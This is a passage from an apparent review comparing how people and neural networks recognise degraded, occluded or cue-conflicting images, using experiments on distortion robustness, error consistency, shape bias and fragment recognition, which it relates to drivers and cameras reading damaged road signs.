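Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images each age group had seen by multiplying the number of seconds a child has been awake by the number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second. If every fixation counts as a new image, a child aged 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million. The model that came closest to this group on the more heavily distorted images had processed 7.2 billion images in training, about nine times as many. The estimate of 779 million is probably too high, because successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene.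 If a child sees one new image per second, the model would have processed 24 to 32 times as many images as the child.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an image. A network called BiT-M, trained on 14 million different photographs, roughly matched children of six or seven in robustness and, by one way of counting, in amount of data. Children also choose where to look and, as Linsley and Serre pointed out, learn from moving scenes. Given these figures, people probably do not become robust just by seeing billions of images, but the figures do not show how much of their advantage comes from inborn structure and how much from richer experience.

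*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* describes experiments with photographs reduced to two tones, which are hard to interpret without a cue. Even with a cue, children of 4 and 5 often went wrong where the edges of a feature were unclear. When asked to find a hat, for example, many picked a hat-like shape in the wrong place. Young children may therefore cope well with noisy pixels long before they can use prior knowledge to reinterpret a confusing image, as drivers can.

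Children born with cataracts provide evidence that early experience matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such children had lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgeons had removed the cataracts. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites work that links a lack of blurry vision early in life to lasting difficulties with faces. Both research groups suspect that the normal progression from blurred to sharp sight is useful, and have trained networks on images that follow it. The cataract cases show that human robustness is not simply inborn, but they cannot show that missing the blurry stage in particular caused the difficulties, because dense cataracts deprive an infant of nearly all detailed vision.

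### When drivers miss a sign

The people in these experiments knew that an image was coming and where it would appear. Drivers have to find the sign first, and they often fail to notice even undamaged signs. In *Drivers and Road Signs* (Johansson and Rumar, 1966), drivers were stopped shortly after passing a sign and asked which one it was. About 78% could name a speed-limit sign, but only 17% could name a pedestrian-crossing sign. Some of the 22% who couldn't name the speed-limit sign may have read it, acted on it and forgotten it, so the share who missed it may be lower. The difference between the two signs suggests that drivers mainly take in or remember what they consider important.

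Eyesight also limits how far away people can read a sign. Sivak, Olson and Pastalan (1981), in *Effect of Driver's Age on Nighttime Legibility of Highway Signs*, found that older drivers could read signs at night only at 65% to 77% of the distance younger drivers could, although the two groups had similar eyesight in good light. If a younger driver travelling at 35 mph could read a sign from 90 metres, they would have 5.8 seconds before reaching it, while an older driver would have 3.7 to 4.4 seconds. The lower contrast of a faded or dirty sign should shorten the reading distance further, probably most for drivers who already struggle in dim light.

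Overlooking a sign is a different failure from reading a 35 as an 85. A driver who overlooks a sign usually continues at the same speed or judges a suitable speed from the road. Cameras don't get bored or distracted, and may well detect more intact signs than drivers do. A fair comparison should therefore measure separately how many signs each misses and how many of the detected signs each misreads. People's advantage on damaged signs is that they misread fewer of the ones they notice.

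### Whether a classifier needs the same mechanism

If people use recurrent connections to recognise hidden objects, adding them to a network might help it too. Tang and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, an early CNN that processes each image in a single forward pass. They trained its final classification step only on whole objects, then tested it on fragments. AlexNet did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, and so did several newer feedforward networks.

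The researchers then added recurrent connections near the end of AlexNet, set so that the network's internal pattern for a fragment would gradually move towards a stored pattern for a whole object. Accuracy rose significantly, to 57%. It was 37% when they fed in a mask after two steps of this process and 58% when they did so after 256 steps. The altered network thus reproduced the human ability to recognise fragments and, roughly, the way masking disrupts it.

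Rajaei and colleagues compared AlexNet with a recurrent network that can pass an image through the same layers repeatedly. Both matched people on fully visible objects, but only the recurrent network did so on partly covered ones. It needed 13 recurrent stages when 60% of the object was covered and 43 when 80% was. However, a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with more layers. Their recurrent network was a rearranged 152-layer feedforward network, whereas AlexNet has eight layers. The result may therefore show the benefit of more processing steps, whether or not the network reuses its layers.

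Kang and colleagues trained 23 network designs on pictures in which one item of clothing hid 50% to 75% of another. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, but recurrent networks did far better than feedforward ones with the same number of adjustable weights. Accuracy depended much more on the number of successive processing steps than on the number of weights.

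The recurrent networks also showed signs of explaining away. Most of them recognised the hidden item better if they had to name the covering item first. When the researchers replaced a network's internal record of the covering item with one from a different picture, the network became worse at naming the hidden item. But feedforward networks also improved when the researchers made them name the covering item at an earlier layer than the hidden one, so recurrent connections are a compact way to explain away the covering item, but not the only way.

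AlexNet differed from the human brain in depth and training as well as in having no recurrent connections, and any of these differences could account for its errors. People's ability to read a damaged sign therefore does not prove that a camera fails because it lacks the mechanism people use. To show that the missing connections cause the misreading, researchers would have to train recurrent and feedforward classifiers of equal depth on the same signs and find that only the feedforward one fails. They would also need signs with added marks, such as tape, because nearly all the experiments on hidden objects removed something from the image.

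## Laboratory comparisons of people and models on the same images

In 2011, neural networks overtook people at classifying ordinary images of road signs in a public contest, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which tested both on the same images. *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, 2012) describes the winning entry, which combined several neural networks trained on differently processed copies of the images. The entry classified 99.46% of the test images correctly and was the only method to beat the human participants. Simpler programs, which applied a linear formula to hand-designed measurements of the edges in each image, scored between 92.34% and 95.68%, according to INI, the German institute that runs the benchmark.

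The test images came from the same collection as the training images, which suits a trained classifier. Degraded signs are harder. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), researchers tested standard recognition methods on sign images with controlled amounts of blur, bad exposure and other faults. Every method became much less accurate. Lens blur, Gaussian blur (a smooth, even blur), exposure faults and video-compression errors reduced accuracy the most, which the researchers attribute to the loss or displacement of the sign's structure. On a speed-limit sign, that structure is the strokes of the digits. Enough blur will close the gaps on the left of a 3 and make it look like an 8 to anyone, so some of the images the algorithms misread may have been unreadable to people too.

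*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) applies the same approach to finding signs in video. Its 2,989 clips come from Belgian roads, and the researchers added rain, snow, haze, blur, faded colour, a dirty lens and other faults at different strengths. The original clips serve as a baseline, so any difference in accuracy must come from the added fault. The faded colour resembles that of an old sign, but the researchers did not add tape, graffiti or stickers.

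Researchers have to show people the same degraded images to find out whether such losses are peculiar to machines. The experiments described below did this with photographs of animals and everyday objects. Their results may make both people and models look more robust than they would be on signs, where a 35 differs from an 85 in only a few strokes. A dog differs from a chair in outline, texture, colour and usual surroundings, so if one of these is damaged, the others remain.

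### Three networks against people in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with the CNNs GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The researchers altered photographs in twelve ways, mostly at several strengths, and recorded 82,880 human responses. Each person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The networks had learned 1,000 narrower categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The researchers therefore added up the probabilities a network gave to all the breeds to get its probability for "dog".

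People and networks did about equally well when the researchers removed or swapped the colours. People were more robust to every other change tested. Their lead was small for low contrast and two changes to the image's frequency components, and larger for random noise, blur, rotation, filtering that left only fine detail, and three kinds of local scrambling called eidolons.

People and the networks also gave different wrong answers. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, but the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 labelled almost every photograph with strong random noise as a bottle. Under one of the frequency changes, it favoured dogs and birds. The number of training images in each category only partly explained these preferences. If a sign classifier has a similar weakness, it could read many different noisy signs as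 the same limit. It would also tend to repeat the error from one frame to the next, so a vote over several frames would not remove it.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks, which are smaller members of the same family, from scratch on altered photographs. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, which shows that the design could handle the damage. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on clean photographs and sometimes worse.

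In the clearest failure, a network trained on either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues compared them only informally and have no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise.

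Training on many distortions at once did not solve the problem. One network could handle all eight distortions in its training set, but its accuracy was only about 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that this method cannot prepare a network for everything, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. If so, a sign classifier trained on mud and fading could still fail on tape. But each of these networks had learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet, which is very little by later standards.

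### How the best models caught up

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people, who gave 85,120 responses. Twelve of the 17 image sets used the distortions from 2018. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

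Models now scored higher than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including 11 of the 12 distortions from 2018. People had held a large lead on some of those distortions three years earlier. They remained ahead on blur, the other 2018 distortion, and on sketches, outlines, silhouettes and the images in which shape and texture disagreed. In all five sets, the viewer must recognise an object from its overall form, with little help from fine detail. Reading a distant or out-of-focus speed-limit sign is similar, so people's advantage on these sets may matter more for signs than five out of 17 suggests.

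The best model, Noisy Student, classified 82.9% of the altered images correctly on average, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images classified 73.3% correctly. Both scored above the human average. A standard ResNet-50 scored 55.9%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that did badly on fragments of objects, scored 43.4%. These averages exclude the easiest version of each distortion and versions so severe that people scored below 20%.

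The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scored 67.7%, nearly 12 percentage points more than the standard version, which was trained on about a million. Vision transformers tended to do better than CNNs trained on the same million images, but in a statistical analysis of all 52 models, only the amount of data had a clear effect by itself. The models also differed in size and training method, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of data.

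Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, also helped. Three models called SimCLR, which had learned from unlabelled photographs, performed unusually well on images with noise or low contrast. To test whether learning without labels was the reason, the researchers compared them with another research group's networks, which had learned from labelled photographs with the same augmentations. These networks did just as well, so the benefit came from the augmentations. The augmentations were cropping, flipping, resizing, colour changes and blur, but not noise, so training on some alterations had improved performance on another. The experiments of 2018 had mostly failed to show this.

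More adversarial training, in which a network learns from small changes chosen to fool it, generally made networks worse at handling ordinary degradation. The researchers tested five ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of this training. Average accuracy was 54.5% for the network with none and 50.1% for the one with the most. Rotating the image a quarter turn caused a 50% drop. A manufacturer that protects a sign classifier against deliberate attacks therefore cannot assume that it is also protected against dirt or bad weather.

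Models overtook people in tests that limited how long people could view each image. In both studies, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image briefly and followed it with a mask to limit their use of recurrent signals, because most of the networks process an image in a single forward pass. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time. In the experiments on hidden objects, the same kind of interruption made people much worse at recognising fragments. A driver faces no such interruption and may have several seconds to look at a sign, and to look again if unsure. The 2021 scores therefore measure recognition at a first glance, and probably underestimate what a driver can read. A camera also gets many frames as the car approaches, so the fairest test would show both people and models the whole approach.

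### New distortions and longer viewing

Another possible reason models trained on huge collections do well on ImageNet-C, the standard test set of degraded photographs, is that their training data included the same kinds of damage. Web-scale datasets contain so many pictures that some are bound to be blurred, noisy or full of snow. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such dataset and easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C.

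Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths. They showed the altered photographs to 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to look and another 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The students gave 11,400 responses and could earn a bonus for high scores. The researchers also tested 58 vision models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" means the highest score for each distortion among the models with published figures.

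| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, slightly tilted strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
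| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

The best models did about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and much better on the other three. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

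Li and colleagues mainly compare the best model with the best person, which favours the models. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people attempted each one, and the highest of 58 model scores will usually be further above the average than the highest of six human scores. But this cannot explain the whole result, because a single vision transformer, EVA-02, beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. It learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and the researchers suggest that such training may help models with covered objects.

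The ResNet-50, by contrast, did worse than the average person on every distortion and barely better than guessing on stickers. Edge-TSR, the research system for reading signs, uses the same design but was trained on signs. So whether machine vision now matches people depends heavily on which model is in the car, which carmakers do not disclose.

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept images and text. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% over the six distortions and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best people. Both models did better than the average person on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, and worse on the mosaic and glitched images. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026.

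#### What the models may have used

The stickers distortion sounds closest to a vandalised sign, but it was far more severe, with patches covering about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues think some models succeeded by using the background still visible between the patches, since a strip of sky, for example, makes a bird more likely than a chair.

Background cannot help in the same way with a speed limit. It may show that the road is a motorway, which makes some limits more likely, but not which digits are on the sign. The models' large lead on shapes and stickers is therefore weak evidence that they would read a partly covered sign better than a driver. Their results on the checkerboard are more encouraging, because that distortion changes only the brightness and leaves the object's outline in place, much as patches of shadow or glare do on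 a sign.

Some of the distorted images seemed almost impossible to recognise, so Li and colleagues checked whether they still contained enough information to be recognised. They further trained a large vision transformer, already trained on a web-scale dataset, on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows.

| Images | Before further training | After further training |
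|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The paper's breakdown by strength doesn't match these figures for shapes and stickers, so those two rows are less reliable. Even so, the gains are large, and the model performed almost as well as before on undistorted images. As in 2018, a network could learn to handle a distortion after training on enough examples.

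The researchers do not recommend this retraining as a way to make models robust, because the retrained model probably relied on cues that people do not use. The experiment does show that images people could not recognise still contained much of the information needed to identify them, so people's scores do not limit what a camera could get from a damaged image. On a speed-limit sign, though, the useful information has to be in the digits.

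### Measuring whether errors coincide

Accuracy cannot show whether a model fails on the same images as people. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for observers with accuracies p and q. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected from their accuracies.

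Suppose a driver and a camera each read 95% of damaged signs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, because both are usually right. If they actually agree on 93%, κ is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. With 200 signs, each would misread ten, including three that both misread. The driver would correctly read the other seven signs that the camera misreads.

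When one observer is much more accurate than the other, κ cannot reach 1. Suppose a person recognises 70% of a set of images and a model recognises 90%. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.66. Even if the model recognises every image the person does, they will disagree on the 20% that only the model recognises, which limits κ to about 0.41. A low κ may therefore partly reflect a model's success on images that people miss.

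The safety problem remains despite that success. If κ is 0.2 in this example, the model fails and the person succeeds on 3.6% of the images, which account for more than a third of the model's errors.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4. (A caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45.) Some of the most accurate models were among those whose errors least resembled people's. But only one person viewed each image, so it is hard to tell whether 0.4 is low compared with how much two people would have agreed with each other.

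In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to several people, so they could compare people's errors with one another. Averaged over all 17 sets of images, people's errors matched other people's considerably better than any model's errors did. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to people, with an average κ of 0.281. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had an average κ of 0.169, lower than the standard ResNet-50's 0.208.

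Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy but raised its κ with people, from 0.178 with none of this training to 0.240 with the most. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose between a classifier that makes fewer errors and one whose errors people would find easier to anticipate.

More accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were still ahead, including blur, but not on the other 12. This may be because a model can do well on blurred images, sketches and silhouettes only by using the overall form, as people do, whereas the other distortions leave other cues it can use.

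Models mostly made the same mistakes as one another. On the sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two CNNs with different designs. It was 0.67 between a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, although these process images very differently. It fell to 0.44 between two ResNet-50 networks when one had been trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles. For the same pair, κ was only 0.09 on the repainted test images.

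In these comparisons, the training images mattered more than the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. If this is also true of sign classifiers, adding a second camera system with a different network would provide less protection than it seems to. Training the second system on different images as well would make the two less likely to misread the same sign.

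### Comparing distortions of equal difficulty

An average over many distortions mixes images that people find easy with images that nobody can recognise. The numerical settings don't give a common scale of difficulty, because there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore arranged the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. They reused human responses from the 2021 experiments for 14 of the 17 sets and compared them with those of 31 models.

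They converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Then they calculated a difficulty score:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

For clean images, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 70% on some distortion, the logit would be 0.85 and Δ would be about −4.6. Any other distortion with the same score would count as equally difficult, however different it looked. A statistical procedure sorted the scores into four groups, from those for almost undistorted images to those for images so distorted that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues compared models with people in the two middle groups, which they call near and far.

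Xu and colleagues used error consistency and misclassification agreement. The second measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer, beyond chance, on images they both get wrong. It would distinguish a driver and a camera that both misread a 35 sign as 85 from a pair in which one reads 85 and the other 55. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result for each model by the result for pairs of people.

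In neither group did any model agree with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models were among the closest in both groups. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers when the distortion was moderate, but less human-like errors when it was severe. The paper's introduction states the reverse, but its abstract and detailed results support the order given here.

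On severely blurred or noisy images, the CNNs' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance. CNNs that make human-like errors under moderate distortion may therefore not do so on a worse image. Vision transformers were often more accurate than CNNs on clean or nearly clean images, but their errors under moderate distortion were the least like people's.

People agreed with each other most under moderate distortion. They tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests something in the image misled them all. Under severe distortion, their errors varied more from person to person. If signs follow the same pattern, engineers could predict which moderately damaged signs will mislead drivers and replace those first. But these predictions would not reliably identify the signs that machine vision misreads, because even the most human-like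 models shared only some of people's errors.

The differences between families of models may come from their training rather than their architecture. Most of the CNNs and vision transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far larger collections of captioned images. Xu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of architecture and training. The human figures are also limited, because each distortion had only about four viewers, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. With more time, people might recognise many of the images they missed, and their remaining errors could follow a different pattern.

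## Experiments on which parts of an image decide the answer

A person and a network may both recognise a cat in a photograph, the person by its outline and the network by its fur. Ordinary photographs cannot show which cue each used, so researchers make images in which the cues indicate different objects, or remove one cue and test whether people and networks still recognise the object.

### Shape against texture

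In the best-known experiment of this kind, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). They used style transfer, which compares images by the responses they produce inside a trained network. The layout of the responses records where the cat's contours are. The look of elephant skin is captured by statistics on which responses occur together, regardless of where in the image they occur. A program adjusts an image step by step until its layout matches the cat's and its statistics match the skin's.

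The researchers made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. They used only originals that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose a category. The instructions they were given did not favour shape or texture.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

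shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 30 of 200 images to the shape's category, 90 to the texture's category and 80 to other categories. Shape bias excludes the 80 other answers, so it is 30 / (30 + 90), or 0.25.

People scored 0.96, while AlexNet scored 0.43, GoogLeNet 0.31, ResNet-50 0.22 and VGG-16 0.17. Lu and colleagues say networks typically score 0.2 to 0.4 and four-year-olds about 0.90.

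ImageNet itself may be responsible, because a network can classify most of its photographs without using how the parts of an object fit together. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. They then gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made surface texture useless as a cue. When trained and tested on these restyled photographs, the BagNet scored 10.0% and the standard network scored 79.0%.

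Training on restyled photographs raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.22 to 0.81. The network also became more accurate than the ordinary version on almost every distortion in the test, although it had trained on none of them. It did worse than the ordinary version on blurred images, which is an important exception for distant signs. The researchers suggest that the paintings used for restyling contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

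The network trained only on restyled images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, down from 76.1%. Training on both kinds of image raised this to 74.6% and still improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### A disputed score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that shape bias does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 0.8, and so does one that does so in 80% and 20%. A higher score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at using texture.

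The list of permitted answers also affects the measured shape bias. When CNNs trained on ImageNet could give any of their usual answers, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to a short list, the averages were 20% and 30%. The shape bias for the same images therefore rose from 0.16 to 0.40.

Many of the images are also hard for people to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The human shape bias of 0.96 may therefore be partly due to people being unable to make out some of the textures.

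Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise half the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by surface, such as strawberries. The test presents each cue in as pure a form as possible and measures how highly a network ranks the right answer among all its classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The network can apparently use shape about as well as texture when the shape is clear. But the new test doesn't establish which cue the network would follow if both were clear and indicated different answers.

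In 2025, Lu and colleagues compared newer models (vision transformers, vision-language models and commercial multimodal models) on the original images. All of them scored lower for reliance on shape than a much smaller ResNet-50 that the team had trained on images imitating the development of human sight. The most shape-reliant version of that ResNet-50 scored 0.90 or more. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a family of vision-language models trained on two billion captioned images. They found no consistent preference for shape on the original images, but a clear one on their own test.

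Other work suggests that the training goal matters. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language guidance during training made networks rely more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images as well as or instead of labelling them, rely on shape much more than traditional CNNs do. Reliance on shape also varied considerably from one object to another. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 therefore fairly describes standard ImageNet networks on the original test, but not machine vision in general.

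### Overall form or local edges

A network that relies on shape may still use only pieces of it, such as a pointed ear or a curved edge. Philip Kellman, who tested infants with the hidden rod, later worked with Nicholas Baker and others to study this question in networks. In the radio interview *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, from Kellman Lab, he describes networks that recognise horses in photographs but might label a glass horse ornament as a hook or a corkscrew. He attributes their success on photographs to texture and context.

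Baker and James Elder tested whether deep networks use overall form as people do by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. This disrupts the whole figure but keeps most of its local outline. They concluded that deep networks fail to capture how people perceive the arrangement of parts. However, the method does not work on symmetrical shapes, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

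Doshi and colleagues used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. The table gives results for four of the 86 models.

| Model | Training | Correct on ImageNet photographs (%) | Both pictures of a pair correct (%) |
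|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, small patches only | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Photographs without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Photographs with text | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The ViT-B/16 and SigLIP models have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on photographs, yet SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. Training can therefore greatly improve a network's use of overall form. The best models did nearly as well as people. BagNet-33 scored low, so the models that succeeded were probably not relying only on the joins between neighbouring patches.

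The researchers also limited which patches each patch could draw on in DINOv2's middle layers. The score collapsed when each patch could draw only on its close neighbours, but barely changed when it could draw only on distant patches.

#### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench tests overall form using images of natural scenes whose elements together make up a large, recognisable shape. Lu and colleagues used 6,874 images, with 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene, and counted how often each model named the shape and how often it named the scene.

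GPT-4o named the shape in 15.17% of images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.24% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.47%, even though they were instructed to look for it. An ordinary ResNet-50 named it in 8.71%, and one trained on restyled photographs in 14.32%. The ResNet-50 trained on images that imitate developing vision did best, at 36.21%. Most other models named the scene about 60% of the time.

The restyled network is the most informative case because it had one of the highest shape biases on the cue-conflict images, yet its internal responses still grouped the IllusionBench images mainly by scene. The multimodal models' low scores are weaker evidence about cameras, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested and a shape made of trees and houses is much harder to pick out than black digits on a white disc.

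#### Open and closed outlines

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) used a task closer to telling a 3 from an 8. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect whether an image contained a closed outline among other lines. It was right 99.95% of the time on new images of the same kind. People, who had to pick the image with the closed outline from a pair, were right 88% of the time.

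The researchers then changed the drawings without retraining the network. It still worked with extra edges and with many curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. People were right 91% of the time when the lines were white instead of black.

A BagNet that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels also reached nearly 90% on the original task. It relied on the loose end of a short line, which usually meant that the outline was open. The ResNet-50 probably used something else, because it correctly classified some altered drawings that the BagNet got wrong. But a model could score well on open and closed outlines without following the outline all the way round.

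### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people cope so well with distorted images because they rely on shape. Noise and snow disturb fine texture but leave the outline fairly stable. When they trained a network on restyled images, its shape bias and robustness rose together, which fits this explanation. However, restyling also exposes a network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces, which could make it more robust whether or not it uses shape more.

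A higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias increased with the strength of adversarial training, but in the 2021 comparisons of people and models, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 less accurate on ordinary distortions. Kim and colleagues offer a reason. On their test, adversarially trained networks had not become better at using shape or texture.

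Robustness is more closely associated with the use of overall form than with shape bias. Across the models Doshi and colleagues tested, accuracy on noisy images correlated at 0.81 with the anagram score and 0.62 with shape bias. Training on restyled images and adversarial training both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Models with high anagram scores also tended to rely more on the object and less on its background.

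These correlations do not establish that using overall form causes robustness either. The models with the highest anagram scores had learned from very large image collections, which improve robustness in other ways. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to make one network use overall form more than another while training both on the same variety of images, then compare them on distortions absent from both networks' training images.

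### Objects broken into fragments

When paint flakes off a digit, the driver has to join the remaining pieces. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with pictures of everyday objects in 12 categories. They replaced each object's contours with separate dots or short line segments and varied their number. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask.

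People were right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments in place, whereas guessing would have been right 8.3% of the time. Without further training, most models did little better than guessing. GPT-4o was the main exception, scoring close to people.

The researchers also retrained the final classification step of each model on 120 fragmented pictures. The approximate accuracies below, in per cent, come from curves they fitted to the results.

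| Share of fragments shown | People | Models with a retrained final step | Models as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35% | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100% | 83 | 44 | 15 |

People and the retrained models were about equal when almost nothing remained, but people gained much more from each additional fragment. Both did better with line segments than with dots, which suggests that a segment's direction helps connect it to the next one. The advantage of segments was larger in people than in the average model.

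Across 1,038 models, training-set size correlated with accuracy on the fragments (0.81), and network family mattered much less. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Even at the highest rate that Huber and colleagues considered for children, a person would need most of a lifetime to see that many images. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that the kind of image may be the problem, because photographers usually choose clear views, so the web has relatively few images of partly hidden objects.

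Small ResNets trained directly on fragmented photographs as well as ordinary ones also became better at recognising fragments, but slightly worse on full-colour pictures. Their shape bias was also higher than that of the network trained on restyled photographs. In a separate comparison of 50 models, those with a larger advantage for segments over dots tended to do better on ImageNet-C, with a correlation of 0.67. This too could partly reflect the size of their training sets.

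### The smallest recognisable crop

Another way to find the parts that matter is to cut an image down until people can no longer recognise what it shows. As Funke and colleagues describe, Shimon Ullman and colleagues did this in 2016 by repeatedly cropping photographs or reducing their resolution until more than half of the participants could not name the object. They then compared the smallest recognisable crop with the slightly smaller versions that people failed to recognise. The difference in recognition rates is called the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.7.

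The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features critical for recognition that the models lacked.

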